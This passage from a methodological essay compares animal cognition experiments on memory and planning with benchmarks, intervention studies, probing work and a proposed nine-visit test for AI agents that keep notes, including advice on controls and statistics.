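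An average over nine tasks also doesn't show what a system can do. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recommends reporting the demands a system can handle, such as the largest maze it reliably solves. In the radial arm maze, an experimenter could keep adding arms and report the number at which the model starts returning to arms it has already emptied. Unlike an average, that number would not depend on which other tasks were in the test.

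### Remembering to do something later

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention later, such as passing on a message when a colleague comes in. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar in conversation. A user mentions that a cello is in the boot of the taxi, talks about other things, and later writes "I've arrived." The model should remind the user about the cello without being asked.

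TriggerBench has unusually good controls. A model must give the warning when it sees only the first remark and the trigger, which shows that the task can be solved, and must not give it when it sees only the trigger, which rules out answering from general knowledge. In some versions, the user has already dealt with the problem or it no longer applies, so the model should say nothing. In others, the trigger comes with a distracting request. The table shows how often three models responded correctly.

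| Model | Warning needed | Warning needed, with a distracting request | No warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |

The last column shows that GPT-5.2 gave a warning in more than half of the cases where none was needed. The other columns alone would suggest that it had nearly solved the task. It remembered the original remark but often failed to account for what happened afterwards, like a person who phones to ask about the cello after watching its owner carry it indoors.

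Zhang and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as where the cello was, at the end of the same conversations. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But it gave unprompted warnings over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40% of the time in the longest. The model could find the fact when asked, but often did not connect it with the trigger. This was not forgetting in the ordinary sense, because the whole conversation remained in the context window.

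An agent needs some memory to pass such a test, because the trigger means nothing without the earlier remark. But the agent may still be simply responding to a cue. If it has stored the rule "on arrival, mention the cello," the word "arrived" will set off the reminder. The agent can pass this way without remembering the conversation in which the cello came up or having expected the arrival.

Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much the trigger resembles the earlier remark. In the TriggerBench category that tests rules set by the user, the trigger nearly always repeats a word from the rule. Accuracy in that category stayed around 90% at 100,000 tokens but fell sharply in the others. For *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) had a language model write 48 similar dialogues and told it to word the trigger differently from the commitment. When the parts of each conversation were ranked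 by similarity to the trigger, the commitment fell in the less similar half in only 17% of one batch and 29% of another. This small, one-person study suggests that writers usually give a cue even when they try not to.

An intention tied to a time is a better test, because nothing in the scene has to change when the time comes. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) puts agents through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any postponed task is due. Some tasks are due when an event happens in the story, and others at a certain time or when something like a new email arrives. The agent sees the clock and the inbox only if it asks to. The menu of postponed actions mixes real tasks with lures under uninformative labels, so picking everything doesn't help.

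The best set-up let the agent decide whether to receive regular prompts to check things. It averaged 65.1% across eight models on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. (The paper's abstract gives this as GPT-5.4's score, but the results show 79.1% for GPT-5.4.) In this set-up, agents completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10.0% of those that required checking something else. Automatic prompts every 30 minutes raised these figures to 60.4% and 15.8%, but also raised false alarms from 178 to 489, seemingly because agents treated a prompt to check as a cue to act.

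A time-based task can become a cued one. A person who has to take a pill at nine can set an alarm and forget about it, and an agent with a scheduler can do the same. Setting the alarm is a kind of preparation, but responding to it later is not evidence of anything more. An agent could also check the clock at every step out of habit. To test for this, an experimenter could run the same week without time-based tasks and see whether the agent checks less often, as it should if it checks because it expects something. PM-Bench also shows a menu at every step, which weakens the test by reminding the agent that there may be something to do.

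In PM-Bench the agent is also given its intentions, so it does not have to work out what will be needed. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) also uses ProactiveBench, which comes closer to testing this. An agent follows people's coding and writing through 233 events and must decide when to offer help that nobody has requested. But what a person is doing may suggest the help, so offering it does not show that the agent was looking ahead. As with the jays, the experimenter would need cases where the present situation is the same and only the expected future differs.

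### What general memory benchmarks leave out

Most tests of agent memory consist only of questions about the past. Bhandari and colleagues used EventQA, a part of MemoryAgentBench that has five long narratives, each with 100 questions about events and their order. Their jay-inspired system scored 61.58 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, 2.66 points above Mem0, a widely used memory system. Scores like these help developers choose between ways of storing and searching text.

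They provide much less evidence about episodic-like memory. The agent reads about events that happened to someone else. It can tell from the question that there is something to look up, and often what. An agent that answers well may still fail to use the same fact when it has to act, as GPT-4o did with the cello.

Keeping track of what happened, where and when is also much easier for software than for a jay. *Simulating Episodic Like Memory in Octopus* (2026) describes a model whose memory is just a three-dimensional table, with one dimension each for what, where and when, and reports that this was enough to reproduce the results of what-where-when experiments with cuttlefish. An agent that logs every event with a place and a date already has such a table. Tests of agents therefore need to focus on what the agent chose to record and how flexibly it can use those records.

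Some researchers do take the original material away. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), a model reads a passage, saves short notes in a store of limited size, and then answers questions with access only to those notes. The server example needed this control, which is easy to add to an existing benchmark.

### A subject that has read about the experiment

Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on text about mazes. Mecattaf and colleagues warn that if a test uses fixed items, later models may train on them and learn the answers. Both the Animal-AI tasks and the code for CheeseBench are public. Even if a model has not seen the particular items, its training data may describe how the experiment works. For example, the data may include the advice that rats should not return to an empty maze arm, which the model could follow without learning anything from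 the rewards.

Training on test items does not guarantee success. Voudouris and colleagues trained two agents on one version of each of the 300 Animal-AI problems, then tested them on all three versions. One would have come 25th of 64 in the competition, and the other 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random. The winners had never seen the tests. But if either of the two trained agents had done well, it would have been unclear whether it had solved new problems or repeated what it had practised.

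A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, and sometimes the prompt says so. The CheeseBench prompt says that the model is in "a behavioral experiment" and advises it to keep track of its position and test hypotheses. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to act as participants in a memory experiment, and based the prompts partly on the models' own suggestions. One prompt in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* includes a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes. Such prompts make sense when the aim is to imitate people, but a model that then forgets as people do may just be following the prompt.

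Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model's score. When Zhang and colleagues had the user add a request for a reminder, without saying when it would be needed, GPT-4.1's accuracy in one category rose from 57% to 100%. Bugaud tried four styles of prompt with one model, and its average score ranged from 30% to 47%. An experimenter can measure this effect by running the same task with and without a mention of memory or testing in the prompt. If the model does well only when the prompt includes the mention, the prompt supplied part of the answer.

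### Disguises, new rules and versions without memory

Keeping the tests secret until training is over, as the Animal-AI competition did, prevents a system from learning the answers, but it may still know the experiment's design. Changing the surface details of a task partly addresses both problems. Animal-AI can generate many variations of a task automatically, which shows whether success depends on an irrelevant detail such as wall colour. The shuffled Agatha Christie novel that Pink and colleagues used was a disguise of this kind. Groff's dialogues show that a disguise can fail without its author noticing, so researchers should measure whether it has worked.

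Changing the rule is a stronger remedy, because a model that recognises the experiment and applies the usual rule will then be wrong. In CheeseBench's delayed choice task, the correct option is always the one that doesn't match the sample. An experimenter could reward the matching option for half the models. In the radial arm maze, emptied arms could refill and unvisited ones stay empty for half the models. A model that relies on the usual rule would do well under that rule and badly under the new one, while a model that learns from the rewards should do well under either. The new rule may be harder to learn, so the experimenter should also check how quickly models learn it when all the information they need is in view.

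That check is a matched version of the task that needs no memory. If a model succeeds when the food is in plain sight but fails when the same food is hidden, poor steering or misunderstanding the task cannot fully explain the failure. TriggerBench's direct questions similarly separated losing a fact from failing to act on it.

Running the hidden version with the agent's memory removed is equally important. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) included an agent without memory in *mini-psych-agent*, which gave language models 25 tasks from human psychology. Other versions had anything from the last six events to a complete record. Memory made the agents' choices fit a model of human behaviour better, but mainly because the choices became more predictable rather than more human-like. So an improvement over the agent without memory still needs an explanation.

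Suppose an agent finds the food in 90% of trials when it is visible and 60% when it is hidden. If the agent still finds hidden food in 55% of trials after the experimenter erases its notes and transcript, memory adds only about five percentage points, and most of its success comes from guessing or a good search method. The 60% score alone would have made its memory look moderately good.

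## Changing an agent's memory and looking inside it

Erasing all of an agent's notes shows how much they help overall. An experimenter can also delete a single note just before a choice and see whether the agent chooses differently. Experiments on animals are rarely this precise. When researchers infused lidocaine into rats' brains before an unexpected question, they could not tell whether the drug had disrupted memory storage or retrieval. With an agent, the experimenter can delete a note after the agent writes it and before it reads the note again.

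Animal researchers do have some precise tools. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) describes rodent experiments in which researchers label the neurons involved in learning something and later activate or silence them. In monkeys and people, drugs and electrical stimulation usually affect whole brain circuits. Nobody can yet delete one complete memory from a brain, or one fact from a language model's weights, without changing related knowledge. Deleting a note from an agent's memory store doesn't change the weights, but the agent may have the same information elsewhere.

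### Deleting, swapping and starting again

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which has to carry one of four files out of workspace 3, takes the file brill, and its notes say "workspace 7: locked archive". To find out whether the note influenced the choice, the experimenter can save the complete state of the agent and its workspace just before the choice, then rerun the choice from that state as often as necessary, with and without the note.

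One run with the note and one without it are not enough, because a language model's responses are usually partly random. *ConMem* (2026), which describes a method for checking how memories affect a model's answers, warns that this variation can look like an effect of memory. If the agent takes brill 60% of the time whatever its notes contain, a run with the note and a run without it will differ 48% of the time. With 200 runs of each, a difference of more than about ten percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, all 400 runs start from the same moment in one history, so the experimenter also needs many different histories to learn what the agent does in general.

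If the agent takes brill less often without the note, the note probably contributed to the choice. But a gap in the notes could also make the agent more cautious, so the experimenter should also test deleting an unrelated note of similar length. If the agent takes brill just as often without the original note, it may never have retrieved that note, it may have the same information elsewhere, or it may prefer brill anyway.

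Swapping the note for one from another run is usually more informative. The replacement might say that the locked archive is in workspace 8. If the agent uses this information, it should stop taking brill when heading for workspace 7 and start taking it when heading for workspace 8. A general disturbance would not produce both changes. If nothing changes, the agent may have ignored the new note because it conflicts with the others. If the replacement says "take brill to workspace 8", the swap may succeed only because the agent is following an instruction.

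Deleting a note is most misleading when the agent has already written down a plan based on it. Suppose the agent read the note about the archive in workspace 1 and added "carry brill" to a to-do list in workspace 2. Deleting the note in workspace 3 would not change the agent's choice, even though the note was the reason for it. To check whether the note mattered, the experimenter can restore the agent to workspace 1, delete the note there and let the agent continue. Repeating this at later points shows when deleting the note stops affecting the choice. As with the rats that could choose an arm in advance, an early decision is a problem for a memory test but not for a planning test.

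*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) deals with a similar problem in conversations. A model's wrong answer can affect both what it saves in memory and what the user asks next. The researchers supply the correct or the wrong answer to each of these processes separately, which produces four versions of the later conversation. An experimenter could do the same with brill by keeping or deleting the note and the to-do list in all four combinations.

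### What happened when researchers changed the record

Some methods use such comparisons to decide which memories a model should see. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's answers without a memory, with it, and with an altered version. *ConMem* compares answers with and without a single memory, withholding the earlier conversation both times. This isolates the memory's direct effect, but may exaggerate its importance in normal use, when the conversation might supply the same fact. Both methods examine a model's answers, which may differ from an agent's actions.

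In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) measured the actions of agents that had to move unlocked log files into an archive and leave locked files alone. Occasional messages told the agents that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agents could always work this out from the full history of events, which stayed in the context window. The researchers changed a different part of the context, the agent's own earlier reasoning and replies. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

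When Qwen3-8B reasoned before every command, removing its earlier reasoning made almost no difference over eight turns: the share of attempted moves and deletions that involved a locked file rose by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. But when the agent had to act without any new reasoning, removing the old text raised the number of forbidden commands from about 1 to 5 per 100 decisions, and from about 1 to 10 for Qwen3.5-9B. The old reasoning was useful, but an agent that could reason again did not need it. In episodes twice as long, removing it did harm even when Qwen3-8B reasoned at every step.

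Old notes could also mislead the agents. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and a message then announced that its lock had changed. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times when it could see its notes and 10 times when it couldn't. With both notes and new reasoning, it moved the file 21 times. An experimenter who looked only for improvements would miss this effect.

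Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped reasoning between histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Across 114 pairs of histories, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it kept the reasoning it had written for that history. When it received its reasoning from the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though its context still contained the correct information. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked.

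This shows that the reasoning caused the action, but not that the agent was using a remembered fact. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The swapped text probably changed the action because it also contained a conclusion about what to do. To test whether a remembered fact influences the action, an experimenter should swap only that fact, before the agent has written a plan.

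### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the subject. In rats, they record from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Once they know which spot each cell responds to, they can use the cells that are firing to estimate the rat's position. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that at difficult choice points the estimated position sometimes moved ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along another.

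In one maze described in *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008), a tone signalled whether the left or right arm would have food. In another, the rat had to learn a sequence of four turns. The forward sweeps depended on the task and the rat's experience, and were associated with rats pausing at a junction and looking one way and then the other. This is what one would expect if the rat were considering each path before choosing.

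Later recordings make that interpretation less certain. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* that the activity switched between two upcoming paths about eight times a second. According to *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026), those sweeps did not predict which path the rat would take.

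Nakano and colleagues propose that the sweeps may come from a fixed left-right rhythm in a neighbouring brain region. They analysed recordings from only one rat, which ran in an M-shaped maze. The sweeps also alternated when the rat was returning and only one turn was correct, and even at corners where it could go only one way. A rat has nothing to decide at a forced turn, so alternation there is hard to explain as weighing options. Activity in the neighbouring region came first, by roughly 35 milliseconds at the choice point.

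They also show how a decoder can make simple activity look like a plan. In their simulation, the activity swept forward 20 degrees to the left or right, regardless of the maze's walls. The decoder could output only places that the simulated rat had visited, so it matched each sweep to the nearest part of the maze. The decoded path looked like a rat exploring the left arm and then the right.

A fixed left-right rhythm explains other findings less well. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* cites evidence that sweeps extend farther towards more distant rewards and respond to places the animal should avoid. Nakano and colleagues suggest testing their explanation in an F-shaped maze, where both arms are on the same side. If the sweeps still alternated between the arms, a fixed left-right rhythm could not explain the alternation.

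Even sweeps that follow the real options might be memories of earlier runs that have no effect on the choice. To show deliberation, researchers would have to show that disturbing the sweeps changes the choice. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Nakano and colleagues cite two experiments that disturbed a brain region that helps drive the rhythm. The disturbance did not affect performance when rats were approaching the choice point, but it did at another stage of the task.

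### A plan that can be changed

With an artificial network, an experimenter can alter the activity that seems to represent a plan and see what the system does. This requires access to the network's internals, which many developers do not publish, so much of the research uses small or openly available models.

The clearest case is a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner cannot come out, so the player has to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no built-in model of how its moves would change the board. "Model-free" refers only to this design, so the agent could still have learned to work out the consequences of its moves.

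The researchers trained probes, simple programs that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it, and from which direction it would next do so. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes that were given only the board, so the network had already computed some of what the first two predicted. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the plans the probes decoded became more accurate.

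Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans by altering its internal activity. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, in which the agent normally took the short one. They altered the activity to represent that the agent would never step on the squares of the short path and would step onto the first square of the long one. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long path, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with about 30% after random alterations of similar size. In levels where the agent had to push a box the long way round, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

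These representations therefore influenced what the agent did over many moves. The researchers specified only the first step of the long path, so the agent had to find the rest itself. The evidence that the agent compares plans by their consequences is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples in which the agent seemed to drop a bad route for a better one.

### Readable information that may go unused

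Researchers have often found information about the future inside language models without showing that the models use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes correctly predicted an agent's next move in a maze 66% of the time. They correctly predicted its next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Even so, the agent might choose each move only when it reaches that point in the maze.

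Rhyming verse is a good test of planning, because a poet who wants to end a line with a particular word has to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an" and not "a". They found such planning in simple tasks, more often in larger models. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead.

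*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information that can be read from a model's activity and information that the model uses. At the end of a couplet's first line, the models' activity already contained information that could support planning the rhyme. But in most of the models, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. These models seem to have used that word directly when producing the rhyme, without relying on the information at the line break.

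An agent may also represent a fact correctly but fail to act on it. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of which files were locked, just before it acted. The model then answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but 32% of its attempted moves and deletions involved a locked file. When the model used its own reasoning instead of the table, the figure was 6%.

### Looking for the path not taken

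An agent that compares two routes might represent the one it rejects. According to Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that language models' internal activity preserved information about correct continuations that the models did not use. Such a result does not show whether a model worked out the alternative or whether the decoder reconstructed it from other clues. Sion proposes four contrasts to help separate these possibilities:

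- Change the rejected option while keeping the choice the same, and check whether the decoded signal changes too.
- Compare the decoder with simpler ones that see only the prompt, the choice or the names of the options.
- Vary how much searching the task requires, and look for matching changes in the model's activity.
- Alter the representation of a possible future, and check whether the choice changes as predicted.

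Bush's Sokoban experiments altered representations in this way. Sion did not, and tested only whether information about the rejected path was readable.

The model, Gemma-4-31B, read descriptions of small networks of places and chose its first action, A or B, by answering with one letter. Each action led through several places to a reward. Sion recorded the model's activity just before it answered and tried to decode the second place on the path it was about to reject. There were six candidate places, and the decoder had to be right in both networks of a related pair. Guessing would achieve this about 2.8% of the time. The decoder was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, and a simple program that used seven features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%.

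This result is weak evidence that the model did not represent the rejected path, because Sion later found that the decoder could not reliably identify even places printed in the prompt. The decoder was a poor test of what the model represented, just as a stick on the ground was a poor test of a gibbon's intelligence.

A better decoder scored about 0.69, but this score was misleading too. Each network had only two places that were two steps from the start, one on each path, so a decoder could identify the one on the chosen path and then output the other. A control that did exactly this scored 0.818.

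Sion therefore designed pairs of networks that made this shortcut useless. Suppose the model chooses A in both networks, and the rejected path can continue through either Rill or Fenn. Rill leads to a reward and Fenn to a dead end in one network, and they swap roles in the other. The decoder has to identify which one leads to the reward.

A decoder that receives only the choice, the two names and the model's representations of those names has identical inputs in both networks, so it must give the same answer in both. "Rill" is correct only in the first network and "Fenn" only in the second, so the decoder cannot do better than 50%, however sophisticated it is. To do better, it needs information that reflects the changed rules.

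The names had identical representations because language models process text from left to right, and the names came before the first rule that differed. Sion checked this directly. But the prompts differed after that point, so even a score well above 50% would not show that the model had imagined following the rejected path. Its activity might reflect the changed rule itself, or a conclusion reached by working backwards from the reward.

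The scoring also needed a correction. Sion had planned to count the pairs in which the decoder was right both times, and assumed that guessing would get 25% of pairs right. But a decoder that always switches its answer between the two networks is either right twice or wrong twice, so it could get half the pairs right by luck. The final analysis instead scored the decoder's answer for each network separately and compared its accuracy with 50%.

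In the first attempt, the decoder scored 0.479 on the rejected path. It also failed a check on whether it could identify the first place on the chosen path, scoring 0.399 when it needed 0.80. After training on more examples and reading a different layer of the model, it passed this check with 0.886. It also identified which continuation of the chosen path led to the reward, with 0.756 accuracy. For the rejected path, it scored 0.521, not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18).

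This second failure is more informative because the decoder had successfully read similar information, but it does not show that the model had no representation of the rejected path. The 95% interval ran from 0.480 to 0.557, so there could have been a small effect. Sion estimates that a new test with 600 groups of networks would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The decoder also read only the moment before the answer and could detect only fairly simple patterns. When the changed rules came before the names, its accuracy rose to 0.703, so some information about the rejected path was readable in that order.

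The model could have planned even if it really had no representation of the rejected path. It could have found the largest reward in the description, traced the route back to A, and chosen A without working out where B led.

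## One complete test for an AI agent

This proposed test for an AI agent that keeps notes adapts the schedule that Amodio and colleagues used with Eurasian jays. Nobody has run it. It checks whether the agent can use its notes from earlier visits to prepare for a coming shortage when its experience of past shortages suggests preparing differently.

### Nine visits and one crate

The agent looks after three simulated weather stations with made-up names, such as Orrin, Tamsel and Veck. In each of nine sessions it visits one station, always in the same order, and checks the rainfall records for errors. Each station has a shelf that either holds charged batteries or is bare. When the shelf is bare, the agent has to charge a battery itself, which takes three extra steps. Nothing suggests that it will ever be able to prevent this. After each session it can write up to 50 words of notes, and the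 software then deletes the transcript.

Each shelf alternates between stocked and bare from one visit to the next. In one simulated world, the shelves look like this:

| Station | First visit | Second visit | Third visit | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin | bare | stocked | bare | stocked |
| Tamsel | bare | stocked | bare | stocked |
| Veck | stocked | bare | stocked | bare |

In the jay experiment, a preference for the second room could look like planning. In this test, the stations don't share a single alternating pattern, so the experimenter can place the upcoming shortage at the first, second or third station equally often.

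The tenth session begins at a depot. The agent learns, without warning, that it can send one crate of batteries to one station straight away, and that it will then visit each station once more in the usual order. It also reads in a notice that every shelf will keep changing from one visit to the next, as before. Veck has had the fewest shortages, but it is the only station about to have one.

The notice deals with a weakness of the jay experiment, which is that a bird might have planned sensibly without noticing the pattern. The agent learns from the notice how the shelves will change, but not what was on them. To use the notice, it needs to know what it found on each shelf on its last visit, which it had no particular reason to record.

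### Five conditions and six kinds of agent

After the ninth session, the experimenter saves the agent's state and makes five copies, so that every condition starts from the same history.

- The first copy keeps its own notes.
- The second has its notes removed.
- The third gets notes from a run on the opposite schedule, with the same stations and work but with every stocked shelf bare and every bare shelf stocked.
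- The fourth keeps its own notes but reads a different notice, which says that each shelf will stay as it was at the last visit.
- The fifth has no notes but sees a complete list of what was on each shelf at each visit.

The table shows how often different kinds of agent would send the crate to Veck, or to the equivalent station in other worlds, if they never made mistakes.

| Kind of agent | Own notes | No notes | Opposite notes | Own notes, shelves stay the same | All facts in view |
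|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a cue at the depot | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Counts past shortages | 0% | 33% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Favours well-stocked stations | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the odd one out | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows a ready-made action | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Plans from remembered events | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that follows cues might choose the first station on the menu or the next one on its route. The experimenter randomises the menu and the position of the coming shortage, so these habits work in only a third of worlds. An agent that counts past shortages chooses Orrin or Tamsel, because each has been bare twice.

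The fourth condition is the most important because an agent that favours well-stocked stations would match the planner in every other condition. Such an agent would send the crate to Veck without considering the next visit. This is realistic, because the Canada jays in *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* stored food where it was usually available. In the fourth condition, the notice says that the shelves will stay the same, so Veck will still be stocked and a planner should choose one of the two bare stations instead. The agent's past and notes are identical in the first and fourth conditions, so a rule based only on the past would give the same choice in both.

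The opposite notes help detect an agent that chooses Veck because its history differs from that of the other two. Veck's history still differs in those notes, but they imply that Veck will be stocked at the next visit.

The agent with a ready-made action has noticed the alternation and written something like "Veck will need batteries next". Writing that note may have taken foresight, but following it at the depot requires none. If the agent has instead written "Orrin keeps running out", it will behave like the agent that counts shortages. The experimenter can read the notes to see which kind of action, if any, the agent prepared.

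If the agent fails when it can see all the facts, it has either misunderstood the problem or cannot work out the answer, and its other results are weak evidence about its memory. The experimenter should run this check with both notices, because an agent that favours well-stocked stations will pass with the first notice.

### Running learners without foresight first

Before testing an AI agent, the experimenter should put some simple simulated learners through the same worlds. One such learner could store a value for each station, starting at zero. After each visit, the value moves halfway towards 1 if the shelf was stocked, or halfway towards 0 if it was bare. Veck's value goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.625, while the values of the other two stations end at 0.25. Using the choice rule from Lind's model with β = 5, the chance of sending the crate to Veck is

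exp(5 × 0.625) / [exp(5 × 0.625) + 2 × exp(5 × 0.25)] = 0.77.

This learner would choose the planner's station in about 46 of 60 worlds, although nothing in it represents a future visit. An experimenter who compared it only with random guessing would conclude that it could plan. But it would choose that station about as often when given a notice that the shelves would stay the same, whereas a planner would then avoid it. A second learner that preferred stations with low values, as the compensatory caching hypothesis suggests, would choose Veck about 7% of the time.

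Simulations can also show which ability each condition tests. When Brea and colleagues removed their simulated jay's memory for hidden food, it became much worse at reproducing the memory experiments. When they also removed the effect of hunger, it became worse at reproducing the experiments on satiety. In this test, the experimenter could simulate a planner that cannot read the notice. If that planner still passed the fourth condition, the design would contain a mistake.

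The simulated learners also make it possible to compare explanations formally, as Amodio and colleagues did with their jays. Suppose each kind of agent follows its rule 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. In one world, the agent sends the crate to Veck after the first notice and to Orrin or Tamsel after the second. The probability of this pair of choices is 0.81 for a planner, 0.22 for a guesser, 0.12 for an agent that favours well-stocked stations and 0.06 for one that counts shortages. These choices multiply the odds of planning over favouring well-stocked stations by about seven. If the agent chose Veck both times, those odds would fall by a factor of 13. The factors from independent worlds multiply, so even a modest tendency soon becomes clear.

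### How many worlds

An agent that guesses in 60 independently generated worlds, with a one-in-three chance of being right in each, would be right 20 times on average. It would be right 29 or more times in about 1.1% of experiments and 30 or more times in about 0.6%, so 29 is a reasonable pass mark for the first condition. An agent with a true accuracy of 50% would reach that mark in about 65% of experiments, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would nearly always reach it.

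This mark rules out guessing but not the simple learner that got 46, so the experimenter also needs to compare the agent's choices after the two notices within each world. Suppose that in 36 worlds the agent makes the same choice after both notices or switches only between Orrin and Tamsel, and in the other 24 it chooses Veck after just one of the notices. If the notice made no difference, the agent would be equally likely to choose Veck after either one in those 24 worlds, and the probability that it would do so after the first notice in at least 19 of them would be about 0.003. The same method works for comparing the agent's own notes with the opposite ones.

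An agent has to pass every comparison, so adding comparisons doesn't make it easier to pass by luck. Trying several prompts and reporting the best one does make a lucky pass more likely. A guesser that gets five attempts at the first condition, each with new worlds, has a 5.5% chance of scoring 29 or more at least once. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing the main comparisons in advance and correcting for their number when there is more than one chance to succeed.

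### A thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

Suppose we run one model 1,000 times in the world with Orrin, Tamsel and Veck, and it chooses "Veck" 90% of the time only because it is biased toward that name. It would be right about 900 times, and a test that treated every run as a separate subject would give a tiny p-value. In a world where Orrin was about to run short, the same model would nearly always be wrong.

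Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an agent's average score. One is variation between tasks, and the other is variation between repeated runs of the same task. Applied to this test, their formula is

standard error² = (T + R / N) / M,

where M is the number of worlds, N is the number of runs in each, T is the variance of the agent's true success rate between worlds, and R is the average variance of single runs within a world. Increasing N reduces only the second term. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time in half of all worlds and 10% of the time in the rest, T is 0.16 and R is 0.09.

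| Worlds | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 percentage points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 percentage points |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 5.2 percentage points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 3.2 percentage points |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard way to convert related results into an equivalent number of independent ones. The method divides the total number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Here ρ is 0.64, so the 1,000 runs in one world are equivalent to about 1.6 independent runs.

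Real evaluations have the same problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran AI systems five times on each of 99 coding problems. Compared with an interval that treated all 495 runs as independent, the correct interval was typically about twice as wide for estimating how well a system would do on similar new problems, but only about half as wide for estimating its performance on those particular problems. The number of runs needed therefore depends on which of the two is being estimated.

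Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. They recommend a type of statistical model that estimates both kinds of variation. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces their work, describes two sets of questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. The average alone would not show that performance varied more from question to question in one set and more between attempts at the same question in the other.

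Testing the agent in new worlds, with new names, orders and jobs, shows whether it can solve this kind of problem or only one example of it. Rewording the instructions shows whether its success depends on a particular wording, and an experimenter could divide the 60 worlds evenly among six versions. But 60 worlds from one program may share a flaw, so it would help if a second team wrote some of them.

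Any claim about AI agents in general requires testing new models. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers from one model may be independent draws from that model, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. If four models each face the same 60 worlds, the sample size for a claim about models in general is four, not 240. The effective sample may be smaller if some of the models come from the same developer and had similar training.

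### What animal research went through

Comparative psychologists rarely have 60 subjects. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* found a median sample of seven both in studies of corvids and parrots and in studies of great apes. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues combined data from 28 papers that had each pooled results from many studies. They estimated that a typical animal cognition study had a 17% chance of detecting the effect it tested for, or 9% after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. On the corrected figures, significant results exaggerated the true effect nearly eightfold on average, and about one in ten pointed in the wrong direction.

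These averages cover many topics and are weak evidence about any particular jay experiment. But they suggest that a striking result from a few animals needs repeating before anyone builds on it. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, warn against expecting results just below the usual significance threshold to replicate consistently. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* reports that a laboratory had trouble replicating its own earlier findings, even with many of the same birds and experimenters. The researchers recommend repeating the original result before adding a new question.

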